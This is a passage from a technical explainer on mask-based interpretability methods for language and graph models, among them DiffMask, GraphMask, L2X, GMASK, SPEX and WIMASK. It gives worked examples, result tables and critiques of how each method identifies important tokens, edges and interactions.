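The other model, a 24-layer BERT, answers questions by selecting a span of words from a passage. In one example, the question is where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. Exact erasure keeps the answer, "Stanford University", and discards almost everything else, including the question. A model given only those words can hardly select anything else. Hard concrete gates fitted to this one example give much the same result. DiffMask keeps the question, the word for practising in both sentences of the passage, and the names of all the places that could be the answer. It discards the Santa Clara Marriott, the hotel where the team stayed, only at layers 13 to 16.

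On the validation set, DiffMask keeps question tokens through more layers than passage tokens. It usually keeps punctuation past layer 17, perhaps because punctuation marks where sentences end, whereas the sentiment classifier doesn't need punctuation at all. Even when the masks in the upper layers remove more than 95% of the tokens, the model nearly always keeps more than 90% of its original predictions. When the model answers wrongly, DiffMask still keeps the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which may mean that the correct span was still a candidate. A mask fitted to a single question would tend to drop those tokens, because it only has to preserve the chosen answer.

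### Shared training and look-ahead

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of amortisation, because the competing methods differ from DiffMask in other ways too. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, ran a cleaner test on graph neural networks, which pass messages along the links between items. Their task is another count. Given 6 to 12 coloured links, the network outputs whether one queried colour is more frequent than another, and it is always right. A correct mask keeps all links of both colours. They learned the same gates with the same objective in two ways, fitting them to each example or predicting them with one shared network:

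| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Gates fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% | 41.2% |
| Gates predicted by a shared network | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

The fitted gates rarely kept a wrong link, but they missed about three quarters of the right ones. Integrated gradients, which also handles each example separately, reached an F1 of 90.8% with a well-chosen threshold. The misses therefore seem to come from searching for the smallest sufficient set, not just from handling one example at a time.

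The difference also appeared in a real question-answering model with three graph layers. The shared network kept 27% of the links, about half of them in the bottom layer, and changed accuracy by only 0.4%. Of the links kept by gates fitted to each question, 0.4% were in the bottom layer and 91% were in the top one. Yet the model depended most on the bottom layer. Removing all of it cut accuracy by 26%, while removing the top layer cut it by only 7%.

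Schlichtkrull and colleagues credit two safeguards: training over many examples and a ban on look-ahead, which means the predictor receives only information available at that point in the model's computation. Schulz and colleagues also proposed a version of their bottleneck in which a second network predicts the mask, but that network takes later layers as input. Because those layers already contain much of the model's answer, De Cao and colleagues consider this version prone to hindsight bias, even though it is trained across many examples.

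### Predictors that take in the whole text

Amortised masks are older than DiffMask. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which keeps a set number k of words. An explainer network takes in the whole text and gives each word a weight. In training, L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax to make k random choices among the words and opens the gate of every word chosen, so at most k words get through. After training, it keeps the k words with the largest weights.

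During training, L2X trains a second network alongside the explainer to reproduce the fixed model's output from the selected words, instead of running the masked text through the fixed model. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this second network as a surrogate for the original. L2X therefore needs only the original model's outputs, not its gradients, but words that suffice for the surrogate may not suffice for the original. The explainer can also learn to encode the label in its choice of words, and the surrogate can learn to decode it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examines this problem for methods of this kind.

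Chen, Song and colleagues did use the original model for testing. They explained a convolutional network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. L2X chose ten words from each review, and the average review had 231 words. When zeros replaced all the other words, the network returned its original label for about 90% of reviews. People who saw the ten words guessed the network's label in 84.4% of 500 reviews. For a recurrent network, L2X chose one sentence per review, which preserved the label in about 85% of cases. With two labels, guessing would be right about half the time, and they did not compare L2X's choices with ten words chosen at random.

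A fixed k also makes every explanation the same size. With k = 10, the explanation includes ten words even if one is enough to classify the review, and ten may be too few for a long review that weighs many points. Training the explainer across many inputs also doesn't prevent hindsight bias by itself, because the explainer takes the whole text as input. In the digit task with k = 1, an L2X explainer could compute which digit is in the majority and, if it is 8, keep a single 8.

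*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction. It trains a surrogate to score how well a prompt and a response fit together, and then a small network that outputs a mask over the sentences of the prompt. Once trained, this network needs no further queries to the language model. But it takes the response as an input, which is look-ahead by design. The training loss works against this, since it rises if the sentences the mask leaves out still fit the response. That should help when two sentences contain the same evidence, but the digit task suggests that it will not always be enough.

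### One mask for each class

L2X and DiffMask produce one mask for each text. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, adapt a method for images that produces a separate mask for every class the classifier can choose. Their explainer, a recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token and class. These numbers multiply the token embeddings of a frozen classifier. The training loss adds up four terms with equal weight:

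- The classifier should find the true class from the masked input.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when it receives the inverted mask, which shows only what the mask hides.
- The masks should be small, and the mask for the true class should stay between a minimum and a maximum size.
- Neighbouring tokens should have similar values, so that the mask forms continuous stretches.

The last term makes the masks easier to read by favouring continuous stretches of input, but a classifier may not use its input that way. The first term uses the true class rather than the classifier's output, so when the classifier is wrong, training pushes the mask towards evidence for a label the classifier did not choose.

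Although the title refers to text, Berman and colleagues tested the method only on DNA. Their classifier, a Transformer with 50 million parameters, assigns sequences of 1,500 bases (250 tokens) to one of 4 superkingdoms, one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. It averages its output vectors over all positions, and its predictions still favored some classes when the whole sequence was masked. Berman and colleagues therefore had to apply the mask a second time, to the vectors just before they were averaged.

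They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, on 103,638 test sequences:

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Masked | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverted mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

The masked sequences do almost as well as the full ones, but the masks don't hide much. Their average value is 0.73, and 67.28% of values are above 0.5. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 lowers performance by 22 percentage points for superkingdoms and 43 for phyla. Since rounding up only restores the original embedding, most of the loss probably comes from the low values that become zero. The classifier had apparently been using tokens that the mask only scaled down, which is the leak that hard concrete gates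 prevent.

Berman and colleagues say the poor results of the inverted masks confirm that the masks separate relevant from irrelevant tokens. But an inverted rounded mask shows only about a third of the tokens, while the rounded mask shows about two thirds, so some of the gap in results would appear with any mask of that size. The experiment didn't include random masks of equal size, which would have shown how much. The tokens hidden by the rounded mask also carry some information, because the inverted masks score 47% for superkingdoms and 28% for phyla, far above the 25% and under 2% expected from guessing.

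In another test, they cut the sequences at the edges of the rounded mask and classified each piece separately, to make sure the gaps themselves did not influence the result. The pieces marked as relevant reached 69.98% for superkingdoms and 36.32% for genera, compared with 47.13% and 9.58% for the other pieces.

### Costs and errors

Learning a mask across many inputs has a clearer advantage in speed. Berman and colleagues trained their explainer in 15 hours and 40 minutes on one GPU, after which it produced masks for all the test sequences in 20 minutes. They compared it with LIME, which explains one input at a time by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies. LIME needed 26 seconds for each sequence and taxonomic rank, or about a month for the whole test set at a single rank. At that speed, training the explainer saves time only after about 2,200 explanations.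 For a few dozen texts, explaining each one separately is faster.

A predictor can fail on inputs that differ from the usual pattern. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows this for Shapley values, which a small model can also learn to predict. In one example, a classifier gives a negative label to a restaurant review that calls the pizza "not amazing on the cheese". Accurate Shapley values, which are slow to compute, show that "not amazing" contributed to the label, but the predicted values don't reflect this. Their mean squared error on this review is 0.31, compared with an average of 0.11 for reviews from the same dataset.

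Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose to find such cases and spend more computation on them. To find them, they either train 20 predictors with different random seeds and measure how much these disagree, or train another network to estimate the predictor's error. For the half of the restaurant reviews that looked most reliable, the average error was below 0.07. For doubtful inputs, they compute a rough Shapley estimate from fresh runs of the classifier and average it with the prediction, using weights chosen to minimise the error. In the pizza example, this lowered the error from 0.31 to 0.07 and recovered "not amazing".

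Masks are harder to repair in this way than Shapley values, which have an exact definition for each input, so any distance from the exact value is an error. If an amortised mask keeps all the 8s and 1s and a fitted mask keeps a single 8, either the fitted mask may be wrong or the amortised predictor may have missed something peculiar to the text. Comparing the two masks doesn't show which.

Fine-tuning a predicted mask on the single input carries the same risk. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) offers this option for image classifiers. A trained network predicts an importance map, then a few gradient steps adjust it to the image. These steps improve how well the map predicts the effects of deleting and restoring parts of the image. For a text mask that minimises the number of open gates, similar steps could recover a missed "not amazing", but they could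 also start discarding 8s.

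## How can masks find tokens that matter together?

Most of the masks described so far have one gate per token, so they score each token separately. This works badly for a phrase like "not good". On its own, "good" makes a review look more positive, but after "not" it can make the review look more negative. One score for "good" cannot express both effects. Separate scores leave out the interaction between the two words, which is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

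### Measuring an interaction

For two tokens, with the rest of the text held fixed,

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

where f(first) is the model's output when the first token is present and the second is masked. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these outputs, with positive numbers favouring the label "positive":

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
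| "good" | +2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 |

If the separate effects added up, the output for both words would be 1.5. The actual output is −1.5, so the interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. Shapley values for the same four outputs are −2 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". They sum to −1.5, but the value for "good" is positive even though adding "good" to "not" lowers the output by 1.

A negative interaction can mean that one token reverses the effect of the other, as in "not good", or that the two tokens are redundant. In the earlier film review, the model gave a probability of 0.95 with "funny", "moving" or both present, and 0.50 with both erased. Their interaction is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45, which is negative because the second adjective adds nothing to the first. We need all four outputs to tell the two cases apart.

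The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds of "positive", starting from 0. The outputs with neither word, each word alone and both words are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is zero. As probabilities, the same outputs are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is −0.28. The words now look partly redundant, although the model has not changed.

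### Joint effects, paths and groups

Researchers also use "interaction" to mean a path or a group. A path is a connection inside the network through which one token's information reaches another token's vector. A group is a set of tokens that a mask keeps or removes together. Neither has to coincide with a joint effect as defined above.

A model can use the connection between two words even when the words don't interact. For example, a classifier might copy information from "funny" into the vector at "moving" and compute its output from that vector alone, adding 1 for "funny" and 2 for "moving". Cutting the connection lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the model uses it. But the interaction is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0, because the connection only delivers the separate contribution of "funny". Real classifiers often have this layout. A BERT classifier computes its label from the vector at the start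 marker, so every word that affects the label needs a path to that marker, whether or not it interacts with other words.

Two tokens can also have a joint effect without a connection between them. "Not" and "good" could each send information to the start marker, and later layers could combine that information there, so closing the connection between the two words would change nothing.

### Masks on groups of words

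Chen and colleagues designed their group mask, GMASK, for models that compare two sentences. In one of their examples, the model correctly labels "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and "a man playing banjo on the floor" as a contradiction. The words that matter are in different sentences, so a method that only combines neighbouring words would miss the connection.

GMASK distributes the words over t groups and learns two sets of probabilities. The membership φᵢ(g) is the probability that word i belongs to group g, and the importance ψ(g) is the probability that group g is the one to keep. At each training step, GMASK draws a group for every word and one group to keep. It multiplies the embeddings of all words outside that group by zero and runs the fixed model on the rest. The Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through these draws. The loss to minimise is

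CE(y, ỹ) − γ₁ · (H₁ + H₂) + γ₂ · H(ψ)

The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's original label y and its output ỹ on the masked sentences. H is entropy, which is highest when probabilities are evenly spread. H₁ is the entropy of the memberships averaged over the words of the first sentence, and H₂ is the same for the second sentence. Rewarding high values of both spreads each sentence's words evenly over the groups, so every group contains words from both sentences. The last term penalises an even spread of importance, so one or a few groups get most of it. Chen and colleagues set γ₁ to 10 and γ₂ to 1.

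After training, a word's score is a weighted sum over the groups:

θᵢ = φᵢ(1) · ψ(1) + … + φᵢ(t) · ψ(t)

A word's score is the probability that its gate is open. Suppose three groups have importance 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If "guitar" has memberships of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is 0.59. If "man" has memberships of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its score is 0.18.

If the model needs both "guitar" and "banjo" for its label, the loss is low only when both are in the group that GMASK keeps, so training pushes such words together. Training doesn't do this for redundant words. If "funny" or "moving" is enough alone, the model can keep its label whether or not they share a group. An irrelevant word can also stay in the important group without raising the loss, because the loss has no penalty for each open gate and the entropy terms require every group to contain a share of the words. The entropy terms can also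 split words that belong together. In the guitar example, Chen and colleagues show "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" divided between the two most important groups.

#### The cost of grouping

One reason to learn groups of words instead of scoring pairs is to save computation. Scoring every pair among n words takes on the order of n² steps, while GMASK, with t groups, learns nt memberships and t importances, which is far less when t is much smaller than n. Sekhon and colleagues still learn a separate gate for each pair of words in a vocabulary, and they use the same gates for all texts.

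In the experiments, however, Chen and colleagues first use a single-word mask to reduce each sentence pair to ten words, then set t to the number of remaining words in whichever sentence has fewer. With five words from each sentence, GMASK learns 55 probabilities for only 45 word pairs, so the saving disappears. Measuring all 45 interactions directly, with the other words left in place, would take 56 runs of the model: one on the full text, ten with one word removed and 45 with two removed. GMASK instead trains on 100 to 1,000 sampled masks for up to 100 epochs. On BERT it took about 43 seconds per example, compared with 13 to 14 seconds for LIME, just over 3 for a noise-based mask and less than 1 for the single-word mask. Unlike the pairwise measurements, though, GMASK can find groups of more than two words.

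#### Results on sentence pairs

Chen and colleagues tested GMASK on four datasets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In Quora, QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two texts are paraphrases. The main measure is how far the probability of the predicted class falls, on average, as one removes the top-ranked words, up to ten of them. The results for BERT were:

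| Dataset | GMASK | Single-word mask | Noise-based mask | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.221 |
| Quora | 0.309 | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.119 | 0.153 |
| QQP | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| MRPC | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

GMASK had the best score on every dataset, though only slightly on e-SNLI. The results were closer on a smaller model that matches words between the two sentences. GMASK led on e-SNLI (0.361 against 0.354 for the noise-based mask) and Quora (0.142 against 0.140 for the single-word mask), but the noise-based mask did better on QQP (0.104 against 0.095) and MRPC (0.109 against 0.091).

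Two other tests also favoured GMASK. The first removes words in order from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two curves. For BERT, GMASK scored between 0.53 and 0.73 on the four datasets, and no other method scored above 0.37. The second test keeps only the most important words. With GMASK's top four, BERT returned its original label about 80% of the time on every dataset except MRPC, whose sentences are twice as long.

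Chen and colleagues take the large gains on BERT as a sign that BERT relies on correlated words. I think this evidence is weak. GMASK starts from the ten words that the single-word mask selects, so its lead over that mask in the main test comes from ranking much the same words in a better order. Longer training may explain the better order as well as the groups do. More importantly, all three tests evaluate a ranking of single words. None compares removing a group's words separately with removing them together, which would show whether the words have a joint effect.

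The examples do not settle it either. For two questions about whether Vikings wore horned helmets, only GMASK ranked both "horned" and "horns" among the top four words. The noise-based mask and the single-word mask both picked a question mark, which Chen and colleagues call untrustworthy. But they are judging how plausible the explanation looks, and BERT may well have used the question mark.

### Masks on edges

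A mask can find paths only if its gates are on the connections. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put them there for graph neural networks with GraphMask, which they tested on the colour-counting task described earlier. In each layer, a node sends a message along each of its links, or edges. GraphMask masks these messages as De Cao and colleagues mask embeddings, with a hard concrete gate z for each message and a learned replacement vector b for each layer. A small shared network predicts z from the message and the vectors at both ends of the edge. The replacement b is needed because a network trained on nodes with many incoming messages may become unstable when most of them are removed, even if their content was irrelevant.

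The question-answering model examined with GraphMask links mentions of people, places and other entities in a set of documents. One type of edge connects mentions with the same wording, another connects mentions in the same document, and a third connects mentions that refer to the same thing. A fourth type, which makes up 73.5% of all edges, joins every pair of mentions that has no other link. GraphMask kept some of these edges in the bottom layer, where they were most of the edges kept, but none in the two layers above. The model apparently uses them only once, perhaps to collect context from all the documents.

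In 99.7% of examples, at least one kept edge led to a mention of the predicted answer. But a path of kept edges connected the question's subject to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, and to the average candidate answer in 69.2%. The model passes evidence to the candidates it rejects almost as often as to the one it chooses, so the paths barely help predict its answer.

Some networks already have built-in gates, and using their values to judge importance would take less computation than training new ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried this on a model that uses a sentence's grammatical structure to identify who did what to whom. They dropped every message whose built-in gate was more than one standard deviation below the average, which removed 42% of the messages and lowered the F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages and lowered the score by only 0.62%. The built-in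 gates evidently scale messages up and down, and a low value does not mean that the model can do without the message.

#### Gates on attention

A Transformer layer also passes messages. Token i receives αᵢⱼ · vⱼ from token j, where α is the attention weight and v the value vector, so the same gate fits:

zᵢⱼ · αᵢⱼ · vⱼ + (1 − zᵢⱼ) · b

For a text of 100 tokens, a BERT with 12 layers and 12 sets of attention weights per layer has 1.44 million such edges, so predicting the gates with a shared network, as GraphMask does, is more practical than fitting each gate separately. Gates can also go on larger units, such as the connections between a model's components.

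Another way to close an edge is to set its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow so that they still sum to 1. If a token attends to three others with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The output may change because the first token's information is gone or because the other two now count for more. Replacing the message after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but it requires choosing or learning a replacement.

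We learn less from a closed edge gate than from a closed token gate. When De Cao and colleagues close an input token's gate, they remove its embedding from the whole computation. Closing an edge gate blocks only one route in one layer, so the same information may still arrive through a third token or a later layer.

### Blocking edges by hand

Researchers can also choose which edges to close themselves, without training a mask. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) does this with Laya, a model that chooses among given answers to a question about a text. Laya is built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and its main network has 28 layers. Each answer option has a name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence about what counts as billing. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the vector at that marker.

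To find out which part decides, Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description. On 951 synthetic questions, their own fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the right name 58.8% of the time and the one with the right description only 33.1% of the time. They next blocked edges with the minus-infinity method. They ranked heads and layers on two kinds of question and reported results separately for two other kinds, where the model followed the name more often:

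| Information blocked | Follows the moved name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| name to marker, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| description to marker, layers 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| name to description, all layers | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| description to name, all layers | 76.9% | 87.8% |

The first results column covers 160 questions of the two held-out kinds, and the accuracies cover 320 questions of all four kinds. Blocking the marker's edges to the question, the text or the other options made little difference. So the name reaches the marker directly, in a few middle layers.

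The name and the description probably have a strong joint effect, even though they do not need a path between them. With the original names, accuracy was 90.6% when the marker could not receive the name in any layer, and 88.4% when it could not receive the description. If both were blocked, the model would have little left to distinguish the options, so the two are probably redundant in the same way as "funny" and "moving".

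A model can also keep a path that it seldom uses. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned other versions on data in which some names were random or belonged to the wrong description. One of these versions followed the moved name on only 11.2% of the sampled questions. But blocking the description edges in such versions raised the share to between 56% and 58%. The training had left the path from the name in place and made the description outweigh it.

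Blocking edges by hand requires no training, can test a specific question and allows a direct comparison with other edges in the same layers. It also has no penalty on open gates, so nothing pushes it to discard a redundant route. But someone has to guess where to look. Khan and colleagues wrote down their predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. They expected the name to reach the marker in the first third of the network, and found the right layers only by trying one four-layer window after another.

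Attention weights would have been a partial guide. Across the windows, the weight on the name correlated with the effect of blocking it (a rank correlation of 0.73, though from only 13 overlapping windows). Across the 448 individual heads, each with its own set of attention weights, the correlation with the effect of disabling a head was 0.01. No single head mattered much, with the largest effect being 8.8 percentage points. Training a mask could be a way to search for combinations of heads or edges that nobody thought of, but if several routes carry the same name, the mask might keep only one of them. The study covers one architecture and only synthetic questions.

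### Sampling removals in long prompts

None of these edge methods measures joint effects on the output, and measuring them pair by pair takes many model runs when the prompt is long. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them one by one by running the model on many versions of the text with different words removed, then fitting a function with only a few interactions. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

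It rests on the fact that any function of which tokens are present can be written as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|T ∩ S| · F(T)

where S is the set of tokens present and the sum runs over every possible set T. The exponent counts the tokens that S and T share. For a pair, the coefficient F(T) is a quarter of the interaction defined above, averaged over all ways of keeping or removing the other tokens. For "not good" alone, it is −3/4. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large, and they find them in three steps:

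1. Choose the removals so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, each of which reveals only the sum of its contents. With few large coefficients, many bins contain just one.
2. Repeat the runs with a chosen set of tokens switched from kept to removed or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its tokens, so the signs over several such sets identify the tokens. The sets follow an error-correcting code, which tolerates some wrong signs.
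3. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, and the search continues.

The number of runs grows slowly with length, from 16,128 for about ten inputs to 43,008 for texts of between 974 and 1,992. (For up to 14 inputs, it would be cheaper to run every possible subset.) To judge the result, Kang and colleagues use R², the share of the variation in the model's output under random removals that the fitted function predicts. They compare it with LIME, which scores each input separately, and with a function that includes every pair, where the input is short enough to compute one:

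| Input | LIME | Every pair | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| Passages with a question, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Passages with a question, 256–511 words | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |
| Articles with a question, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Articles with a question, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

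On the short inputs, scoring pairs of tokens gives most of the improvement over scoring single tokens, and scoring larger sets adds little. This is encouraging for masks that only go up to pairs. On the longer passages, SPEX gives a small improvement.

A high R² also has limited meaning here, because each random removal deletes about half of the text. The fitted function therefore mainly describes how the model responds to badly damaged input, and the interactions that matter in the intact text may be different. The result does look right for the intact text in some cases. In a set of articles with 128 sentences, for example, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

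Tens of thousands of runs are still too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*, with equally good fits on film reviews and image captions. They noticed that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. When they left out one token at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because each branch adds one token to those already tested. ProxySPEX therefore removes words at random, fits many small trees to the model's outputs, and computes the coefficients from the trees.

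A single tree is enough for "not good". It first tests whether "not" is present. Without "not", adding "good" moves the output from 0 to 2. With "not", it moves the output from −0.5 to −1.5. Subtracting the output with "good" from the output without it, then halving, gives −1 when "not" is absent and 0.5 when it is present. Half the difference between these, (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75, is the coefficient for the pair, which matches the value above.

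About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions for film reviews and image captions. Across four datasets, the fits were roughly 15% to 25% better than those of a linear model with one score per input. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in runs, about threefold for a small sentiment classifier and fivefold for a larger model of images and text. (Anyone repeating the question-answering tests should know that the main text and the appendix name different Llama models.)

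The observation about smaller sets follows partly from how the coefficients are defined. If the output changes only when several tokens are all present, every subset of them gets a coefficient of the same size, so trees should handle such cases well. Trees have trouble when a set has a large coefficient but its subsets have none, which Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations with sets of five tokens. They also warn that if the trees fit the model's outputs poorly, the interactions may not represent the model. Comparing the trees' predictions with the model's outputs on new removals gives some protection against this.

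## How are a word mask and a word-pair mask learned for a whole vocabulary?

SPEX and ProxySPEX find interactions in one text at a time, which takes too much computation for a software tester with thousands of test sentences. The tester could instead use a single list of the words and word pairs that matter to a model in general. Sekhon and colleagues learn such a list with WIMASK, a layer with one gate for each word in the vocabulary and one for each pair of words. After training, the gate for "good" has the same score in every sentence, and so does the gate for the pair "not" and "good".

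### The layer step by step

WIMASK sits between the embeddings and the rest of the fixed model. During training, each gate opens or closes at random, and the Gumbel-softmax lets gradient descent adjust its probability of being open. The layer processes a text as follows:

1. Take the embedding xᵢ of every word i in the text.
2. Look up the pair gates for the words in the text. The words whose gate with word i is open are the neighbours of i.
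3. Multiply the neighbours' embeddings by a weight matrix W, average the results, set negative numbers to zero (a function called ReLU), and add what remains to the word's own embedding:

   eᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(average of xⱼW over the neighbours j)

4. Multiply the result by the word gate zᵢ, which is 0 or 1:

   x′ᵢ = zᵢ · eᵢ

5. Run the fixed model on the vectors x′ᵢ.

In this example, the review is "Simply not good" and each word's embedding has two numbers. The only open pair gate joins "not" and "good". The word gate of "simply" is closed, the other two word gates are open, and W leaves its input unchanged.

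| Word | Embedding | After the pair mask | After the word mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "simply" | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) |
| "not" | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| "good" | (2, 1) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |

"Good" gains only 0.5 from "not", because the ReLU discards the −1. "Not" gains both numbers of "good" and ends up far from its original embedding. "Simply" has no neighbours, so it stays the same until its word gate sets it to zero.

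Because of the order of the steps, closing the word gate of "not" would put zeros for "not" in the last column, but "good" would still contain the 0.5 it received. A closed word gate therefore hides a word completely only if the word's pair gates are closed too.

### The loss

Training adjusts the layer to minimise

CE(y, ŷ) + β₁ · KL(word gates) + β₂ · KL(pair gates) + β₃ · (sum of the pair gates)

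The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's original output y and its output ŷ with the layer in place. The two KL terms measure how far the gates are from a coin toss. A gate that is open with probability p adds

log 2 + p · log p + (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.5 and rises to 0.69 at p = 0 and p = 1. The last term penalises open pair gates. Sekhon and colleagues set all three weights to 0.001.

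In the example, suppose the original model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 and the model with the layer gives it 0.80. The cross-entropy is then 0.362, compared with 0.325 for identical outputs. Let the scores be 0.5 for "simply", 0.9 for "not" and for "good", 0.8 for the pair "not" and "good", and 0.3 for each of the other two pairs. The KL terms are 0.736 for the words and 0.357 for the pairs, and the pair gates add up to 1.4. These three penalties, each multiplied by 0.001, total 0.0025. The change in the prediction raised the loss by 0.037, about 15 times as much, so the loss mostly measures how well the prediction is preserved.

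The KL terms come from the information bottleneck, which needs a prior, an assumption about the gates made before training. Chen and Ji use the same coin-toss prior, Bernoulli(0.5), in VMASK, the word mask that they train together with a classifier. They choose it because it gives keeping and masking each word equal probability. But the prior stays in the loss throughout training, so it keeps pulling every gate towards 0.5.

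### What the scores mean

The methods of De Cao and colleagues and of Louizos and colleagues penalise every open gate, so a gate that doesn't affect the output closes. WIMASK doesn't penalise open word gates. If masking a word has no effect on the output, only the KL term influences its gate, which settles at 0.5.

We can work out where any gate settles. Let Δ be the average rise in the cross-entropy when the gate is closed instead of open. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

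- for a word gate: log(p/(1 − p)) = Δ/0.001
- for a pair gate: log(p/(1 − p)) = Δ/0.001 − 1

The −1 comes from the penalty on open pair gates, which has the same weight as the KL term.

| Effect of closing the gate (Δ) | Score of a word | Score of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.5 therefore means no effect in the word mask but a small useful effect in the word-pair mask. A word score well below 0.5 would mean that the layer reproduces the original prediction better without the word.

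The scores also saturate quickly. In the example, the shift from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the cross-entropy by 0.037. If masking a word had that effect on average, its score would be indistinguishable from 1. After full training, the scores would separate words with almost no effect from the others but not show which of the others matters most.

Training may stop long before that point. Chen and Ji use Adam, an optimiser that changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step. Sekhon and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.00001. If they also used Adam and kept that rate for the gates, moving a pair gate's log-odds by 1 would take about 100,000 steps. Scores between the extremes may then partly reflect how often training adjusted a gate.

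VMASK provides some evidence that irrelevant words end up near 0.5. In a recurrent network trained on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the ten most frequent words all scored about 0.5. The ten highest-scoring words expressed sentiment and scored above 0.8, including rare ones such as "craveable".

#### From probabilities to zeros and ones

Sekhon and colleagues write both masks as zeros and ones, which they need to select neurons for their coverage measure, but they give no cut-off for turning a probability into a 0 or a 1. QData's *MNCOVER* (2022), the code released with the method, provides the trained masks as downloads. Its published commands have options for settings such as maximum sentence length, but none for a cut-off.

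The choice would make a large difference. Irrelevant words settle at 0.5, so with a cut-off of 0.5, small training errors would determine which of them count as important. Irrelevant pairs would mostly fall below the cut-off. Drawing each gate at random would keep about half of the irrelevant words and a quarter of the irrelevant pairs, and the selection would change with each draw. Chen and Ji avoid the problem in VMASK by multiplying each embedding by its score when the trained classifier makes a prediction, which halves the embedding of an irrelevant word.

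### What stays fixed

Training leaves the model's own weights fixed but changes the matrix W in Sekhon and colleagues' main formula. For BERT's embeddings of 768 numbers, W has 589,824 weights, so the layer could learn to do more than mask. For example, W could learn to turn the embedding of "good" into a vector that makes the model predict "positive" wherever it appears. Adding that vector to a neighbouring word could preserve the prediction, but the evidence for it would come partly from the layer rather than from how the model itself processes "good".

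The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out W. It also divides the sum according to how many neighbours each of the two words has, and its simplified version for two words adds each word's own embedding a second time. For "good" in the example, that version gives (3, 2.5) instead of (2, 1.5). Without W, the layer can add only unaltered embeddings, so it is much less able to produce the right prediction by itself. How far we can trust the published masks therefore depends on which formula produced them.

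*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of the layer, called WIGRAPH. This version drops the matrix W, on the assumption that the classifier has already learned what W would contribute. It also replaces the ReLU with a smoother function that lets small negative numbers through.

#### Pair gates add messages

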